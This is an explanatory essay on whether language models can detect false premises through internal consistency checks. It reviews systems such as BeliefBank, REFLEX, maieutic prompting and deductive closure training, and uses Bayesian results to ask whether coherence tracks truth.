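Because the argument is valid, its conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. If the model also has the true belief that the palace is in Paris, it can infer that the conclusion is false, and so that at least one premise is too. The same link that leads from a false premise to a false conclusion lets the model reason back from the conclusion to the premise. The simplest form of this inference is modus tollens: if P then Q, but not Q, so not P.

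There are good reasons to expect a model to find false premises by checking its beliefs against each other. True statements never contradict each other, so any real contradiction among its beliefs proves that at least one of them is false. A false premise also has many consequences the model can check. If Cogolin were France's capital, the president, the National Assembly and most foreign embassies would be based there. If a model works out 20 consequences, and each has an independent 10% chance of contradicting something it firmly believes, it has an 88% chance of finding at least one contradiction. It can check more consequences by reasoning for longer, and it doesn't need an answer key.

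Models may also be better at relating statements to each other than at judging them one by one. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, give the example of a model that can't give Charlie Chaplin's age at death. Given the statement that he lived from 1889 to 1977, the same model may work out his age and infer that he wasn't alive in the 21st century.

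Elon Musk has claimed that Grok 3, a model from his company xAI, does something like this. Bloomberg's *Musk Says xAI’s ‘Scary Smart’ Next Model Chatbot Coming in Weeks* (2025) reports that he praised the model by video link at the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2025. ThePrint quotes him as adding that Grok 3 goes back and forth through its data, "tries to achieve logical consistency" and removes data that is wrong. Musk gave no details of the method and no test results. He also said the removed data doesn't agree with reality, but a check for logical consistency only compares data with other data.

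### Which statement should the model give up?

A contradiction shows that something is false without showing what. Let P be "Cogolin is the capital of France" and Q be "the Élysée Palace is in Cogolin". Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

- P: 0.9
- If P then Q: 0.8
- Not-Q: 0.7

These three statements can't all be true, and the model's probabilities for them are also inconsistent. By Adams's theorem, the uncertainty of Q should be at most the sum of the uncertainties of the first two statements, 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The model should therefore give Q a probability of at least 0.7, but it gives Q only 0.3.

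An obvious repair is to keep the most probable set of verdicts that contains no contradiction. If we treat the three probabilities as independent judgements, the probability of a set of verdicts is their product. Accepting all three statements would give 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, but logic rules this out. Rejecting a statement with probability p replaces p with 1 − p in the product, so the cost of rejecting it, on a logarithmic scale, is its log-odds:

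cost = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Statement rejected | Cost | Product |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2.20 | 0.056 |
| If P then Q | 1.39 | 0.126 |
| Not-Q | 0.85 | 0.216 |

The simplest way to remove the contradiction is to give up not-Q. The model then concludes that the Élysée Palace is in Cogolin, which leaves it with two false beliefs instead of one.

The repair goes wrong because the model's probabilities reflect how often each claim appeared in its training text, not whether the claim is true. If P is false but has a probability of 0.9 because it appeared often, the repair keeps P and discards a true claim that appeared less often.

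A more cautious repair keeps all the possibilities open and recalculates their probabilities. Logic allows four combinations of P and Q, with products of 0.216 (both true), 0.126 (only P true), 0.056 (both false) and 0.024 (only Q true). Dividing each by their total, 0.422, shows that simply rejecting not-Q has only a 51% chance of being right about all three statements, by the model's own probabilities. Not-Q falls from 0.7 to 0.43. P, the false premise, falls from 0.9 to 0.81, so the model is less sure of it but still leans towards it.

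More links can reverse the result. Suppose the model also believes, with a probability of 0.7 each, that the National Assembly isn't in Cogolin and that the German embassy isn't either, and links each belief to P with a probability of 0.8. To keep P, it now has to give up three true beliefs, whose log-odds add up to 3 × 0.847, or about 2.54. P's log-odds are only 2.20, so the model gives up P. With only two such beliefs, it would have kept P.

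This works only if the three beliefs are separate pieces of evidence. Three wordings of one belief would also add up to 2.54, though they provide no more evidence than one.

### Early systems that repaired contradictions

Researchers built several systems on this idea between 2021 and 2024. The models they used are far weaker than current ones, so their scores matter less than what made the repairs succeed or fail.

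#### BeliefBank

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) asked a question-answering version of T5-large, an older Google model, to judge simple statements about 85 animals and plants. A separate program stored the answers alongside 2,612 constraints, for example that a dog has a tail or that nothing is both a bird and a fish. Each changed answer added a penalty that depended on the model's confidence, and each broken constraint added one with a weight the researchers had tuned. A solver then looked for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty.

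For example, the model's beliefs included both that a pine is a plant and that it is a vertebrate. Dropping "plant" would have violated several other constraints, because another of the beliefs was that a pine is a tree. The solver therefore correctly dropped "vertebrate".

The answers satisfied 96.0% of the applicable constraints, up from 72.5%. The F1 score, which combines the share of true statements a system accepts with the share of its accepted statements that are true, rose from 69.3 to 85.8. When the researchers also reminded the model of its relevant earlier answers before each new question, the score reached 86.6.

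However, people supplied much of the truth in this system. The researchers took the constraints from databases of general knowledge and removed incorrect implications by hand. They also labelled some of the statements by hand and used the same constraints to work out the labels of others. This gave the solver an advantage, because the answer key was bound to agree with the constraints.

Even so, some repairs changed correct beliefs to false ones. The model correctly believed that a rat is not a cat, but it also believed that rats have tails and catch mice. Each of these is weak evidence that a rat is a cat, and together they outweighed the belief that it is not.

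#### REFLEX

A later system, REFLEX, found the links itself. In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) asked an 11-billion-parameter T5 model why each possible answer to a question might be true, then why each reason might be true, and so on. They also asked it whether each reason was true and whether the reasons supported the answer. This produced a network averaging over 350 statements per question, which a solver then made as consistent as possible.

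| Test | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

The answers became much more consistent but hardly more accurate. This suggests that much of BeliefBank's improvement came from the people who supplied its constraints, though the two studies also used different models and questions.

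One of REFLEX's mistakes closely resembles the example with P and Q. Asked which kind of water reservoir could always provide fresh water, the model correctly rejected river deltas. But it firmly believed that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water. The solver kept both false premises and changed the correct answer to fit them.

Kassner and colleagues read 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, the solver kept false beliefs because the model's confidence in them was too high or there was too little evidence against them. In about another 30%, the model never produced the rule it needed. For example, it concluded that a person can't survive losing a lung because it didn't produce the fact that people can live with one lung.

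#### Maieutic prompting

In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) made GPT-3 argue both sides of each question by completing "True, because" and "False, because", then do the same for the reasons it gave. When the question was whether Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars, one reason it gave for "false" was that he is a character in Star Trek.

GPT-3 sometimes agreed with a statement and with its opposite. It accepted both that one comes before zero and that one comes after zero. Jung and colleagues therefore discarded a line of argument unless it led to a statement on which the model gave opposite verdicts for the statement and its negation. They weighted such a statement E by

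weight = (T(E) − T(not-E)) / (T(E) + T(not-E))

where T is the probability that the model answers "true". If the model gives E 0.9 and its negation 0.1, the weight is 0.8. If it gives the negation 0.6, the weight falls to 0.2. This filters out statements that the model would accept either way, but a falsehood learned from many documents could still get a high weight, since the model would accept it and reject its negation.

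A solver then picked the verdicts that best satisfied these weights and the links between statements. On CREAK, a set of claims about people, places and things, this method gave the right verdict 85.2% of the time, compared with 64.8% for ordinary chain of thought and 70.5% for a vote over 20 chains.

Part of this improvement came from a small separate model that judged which statements supported or contradicted each other. On another test, Com2Sense, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 65.6% when the researchers used GPT-3's own probabilities for these judgments, which was still better than the 61.4% from voting. Making GPT-3 argue for both answers also helped, as accuracy was 68.4% when it gave explanations without an assigned answer.

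#### Deductive closure training

The systems described so far did not change the model's weights, so the model would still express its original belief the next time someone asked it directly. Akyürek and colleagues used the repairs as training data. Their method has a model write claims, then write statements that each claim implies or contradicts. The model estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and a program finds the most probable way to label the statements true or false without a contradiction, as in the example with P and Q. Finetuning then teaches the model these labels.

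With no outside information, this method raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B on CREAK from 71.7% to 83.5%. Finetuning only on the model's own most confident claims, without implications or contradictions, reached 80.0%. Including the implications and contradictions but skipping the consistency check gave 77.5%. The check seems to have added about six points, but accuracy varied by around three points between repeated runs. The model also became less likely to accept two conflicting claims, such as that the actor Zendaya grew up in the US and that she grew up in Scotland. It accepted both claims in 19.2% of pairs, down from 34.4%.

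Akyürek and colleagues prove that training a model on text it wrote improves its answers under certain conditions. Suppose at least a share p of the model's answers to related questions are correct. Training improves its answer to a new question if seeing a correct related answer multiplies its accuracy on that question by at least 1/p. For example, if the model is right 40% of the time and p is 0.8, its accuracy after seeing a correct related answer has to be at least 50%. If p is only 0.3, its accuracy would have to be 133%, which is impossible, so the theorem doesn't guarantee improvement on that question. The theorem covers a simplified version of the method without the consistency check, so it doesn't show that checking for contradictions leads to the truth.

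The method can also start from a statement that someone supplies as true. In one experiment, the researchers inserted ten counterfactual statements as facts and asked questions that depended on their consequences. Llama answered 41.7% of these correctly after the best version of the method, compared with 0.7% after ordinary finetuning on the statements. The method had therefore taught Llama the consequences of false premises. Akyürek and colleagues warn that people could use it to train models on logically consistent falsehoods.

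### Recent methods that reward consistency

Newer methods mostly look for a whole set of answers that fit together, instead of repairing one contradiction at a time. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that several of them, including debate between copies of a model, pursue roughly the same goal. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability:

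coherence = log₂ [p(a₁) × p(a₂ | a₁) × p(a₃ | a₁, a₂) × …]

Here p(a₂ | a₁) is the probability the model assigns to the second answer given the first. A program searches for coherent answers by repeatedly picking a question and having the model answer it again, given its current answers to all the other questions.

An invented example shows how this can correct a false premise. Asked for the capital of France, a model gives Cogolin a probability of 0.6 and Paris 0.4. After answering Paris, it places the Élysée Palace in Paris with a probability of 0.95. After answering Cogolin, it is split evenly between the two. The joint probabilities are:

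- Capital Paris, palace in Paris: 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38
- Capital Cogolin, palace in Paris: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- Capital Cogolin, palace in Cogolin: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

The true pair of answers is more probable than the false pair, even though Cogolin was the more probable capital on its own. But if training had also taught the model that the palace is in Cogolin, so that this answer followed with a probability of 0.95, the false pair would be more probable, at 0.57.

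Qiu and colleagues accept that information about the right answers has to come from somewhere, and they say it comes from pretraining. Their main theorem is, roughly, that a search for coherence has the best worst-case guarantee when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. A pretrained model is usually the closest approximation available. But where its training text was systematically wrong, the approximation is poor, so the guarantee is weak where a correction would be most useful.

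One method they discuss, internal coherence maximization (*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, 2025), searches for labels, such as true or false, that the model can predict from each other and that don't conflict logically. In one version, when the labels in a group conflict, a program keeps the one the model is most confident about and changes the others to fit. With the probabilities in the Cogolin example, it would keep P.

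The labels can also be consistent with each other but track something other than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports tests of such methods on LIAR, a set of political statements with fact-checkers' verdicts, using prompts that asked whether each statement was factually correct. For all but one type of method, the resulting labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. Sorting statements by party also produces consistent labels, and party seems to have been the more prominent pattern for the models.

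Reinforcement learning can also reward consistency. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) describes a reward for reasoning whose intermediate states consistently support its answer. The paper argues that majority voting amplifies the most common error, whereas this reward may give no credit to wrong answers because the reasoning behind them tends to be inconsistent. That seems plausible for calculation errors but less so for a false premise that the model firmly holds, since every step may then support the same wrong answer.

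*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) uses a related method to train models that judge whether a text follows a set of rules. The reward depends on whether a model's overall verdict agrees with separate verdicts on each rule. The same model produces those separate verdicts before training, with two samples per rule, and they stay fixed. If the original model misreads a rule, the reward favours an overall verdict that repeats the mistake.

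*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) treats internal consistency as a measurable proxy for a model's quality. How good the proxy is depends on how agreement between beliefs relates to their truth, a question philosophers have studied since long before language models existed.

### Does agreement make beliefs more likely to be true?

A set of beliefs can be consistent and entirely false. If a model has learned a coherent error from its training text, it can't find the error by checking its beliefs against each other, because they contain no contradiction. But beliefs that fit together better might still be more likely to be true.

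For comparison, witnesses to a crime can provide strong evidence by agreeing, even if none of them is very reliable alone. Suppose a statement has a 10% chance of being true, and each witness is four times as likely to make it if it is true as if it is false. After one witness makes the statement, its probability is 31%. If the witnesses reach their views independently, it rises to 64% after two and 88% after three.

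Agreement raises the probability of a claim only if the sources are to some extent independent and each has some credibility of its own. The philosopher Erik Olsson stresses both conditions in *Against Coherence* (2005). If the second and third witnesses merely repeat what the first told them, the probability stays at 31%. If each witness is no more likely to make the statement when it is true than when it is false, the probability stays at 10% however many of them agree.

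Even with independent witnesses, there is no general rule that a more coherent set of statements is more likely to be true. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed this in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). They assume that each witness reports one statement, that the reports are independent given the facts, and that all the witnesses are equally reliable. For three statements, the probability that all of them are true after the reports is

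a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

Here, before anyone reports, a₀ is the probability that none of the statements is false, a₁ is the probability that exactly one is false, and so on. x is how likely a witness is to report a statement if it is false, divided by how likely they are to report it if it is true. It is close to 0 for reliable witnesses and close to 1 for useless ones.

The following sets are invented. Both have the same 10% chance of being entirely true beforehand, so neither has a head start.

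| | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | All true if x = 0.1 | All true if x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 77% | 31% |
| Set B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 85% | 29% |

Set B is more likely to be entirely true if the witnesses are reliable, but set A is more likely to be if they are less reliable. A measure of coherence depends only on how the statements relate to each other, so it ranks the two sets in the same order in both cases and is wrong in one of them. Under these assumptions, the problem doesn't arise with only two statements. Olsson reaches a similar negative result even for two witnesses who say the same thing, when each may be fully reliable or guessing and nobody knows which.

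Coherence can still be evidence under these results, because agreement between independent and fairly reliable sources makes a claim more probable. A language model's beliefs only partly meet those conditions. They have some credibility, since most of a strong model's statements about common subjects are true. Their independence is more doubtful, because one set of weights produces all of them, and those weights were trained on text in which people copy from each other.

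A little evidence suggests that falsehoods also cluster within documents. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examines news articles in which annotators had marked every event as certainly true, certainly false or uncertain. Among the certain cases, about 2.1% were marked false. If these had been scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high. But such labels usually record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so many of the "false" events were probably things that an article correctly denied.

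### Which false premises can a model catch this way?

A consistency check works best when a false premise is isolated among true beliefs that the model holds firmly. In a model that otherwise knows France well, the check would have a good chance of catching the claim that Cogolin is the capital of France. That claim conflicts with beliefs about the president, the parliament, the embassies and the railways, which the model learned largely from different texts.

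The wrong year for Mary Engle Pennington's entry into the Hall of Fame is much harder to find this way. Few other beliefs depend on whether it was 2018 or 2019, so the model can make all of its beliefs consistent without correcting the year.

Outdated facts are also difficult because they often support each other. If a model has read only one article about a new prime minister, a consistency check may find the contradiction but lead it to reject the new fact, because facts about the old government are more numerous and appeared more often in training. Synthetic document finetuning can similarly surround a false claim with supporting details, so a consistency check may keep the claim and reject a true belief that conflicts with it.

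*VAL-Bench* (2025) raises the possibility of using disagreement in the training text to decide how firmly a model should hold a belief. The model would give up a belief less readily if the text was consistent about it than if the text contained disagreement. This would help where people argue openly about a false claim, but a myth that nobody denies would become one of the model's firmest beliefs. The paper also notes that researchers can't yet measure contradiction directly in a network's internal representations, which makes it harder to build such a check into pretraining.

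A false premise can survive even if it conflicts with many of the model's true beliefs, because too few of them may come up while the model reasons. In the example with P and Q, the model needed three conflicting beliefs before it gave up P. Suppose it holds ten such beliefs, and each has an independent 20% chance of coming up. At least three then come up only 32% of the time. If each has a 50% chance, at least three come up 95% of the time. If the model holds only three such beliefs, each with a 50% chance, all three come up 12.5% of the time.

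A model may not look for these beliefs unprompted. The reasoning models that Yang and colleagues tested often stopped to reconsider, but only within the line of reasoning they were already following. Asking a model to argue that its premise is false makes the relevant beliefs more likely to come up. This may explain why GPT-3 did better when it had to argue both sides.

A few outside corrections can also help a consistency check resolve contradictions correctly. In a small test with BeliefBank, a person corrected all the wrong answers in the first tenth of the questions, and the solver handled the rest as before. The final F1 score rose by two points more than the corrections alone accounted for, because the corrected beliefs helped the solver fix others.
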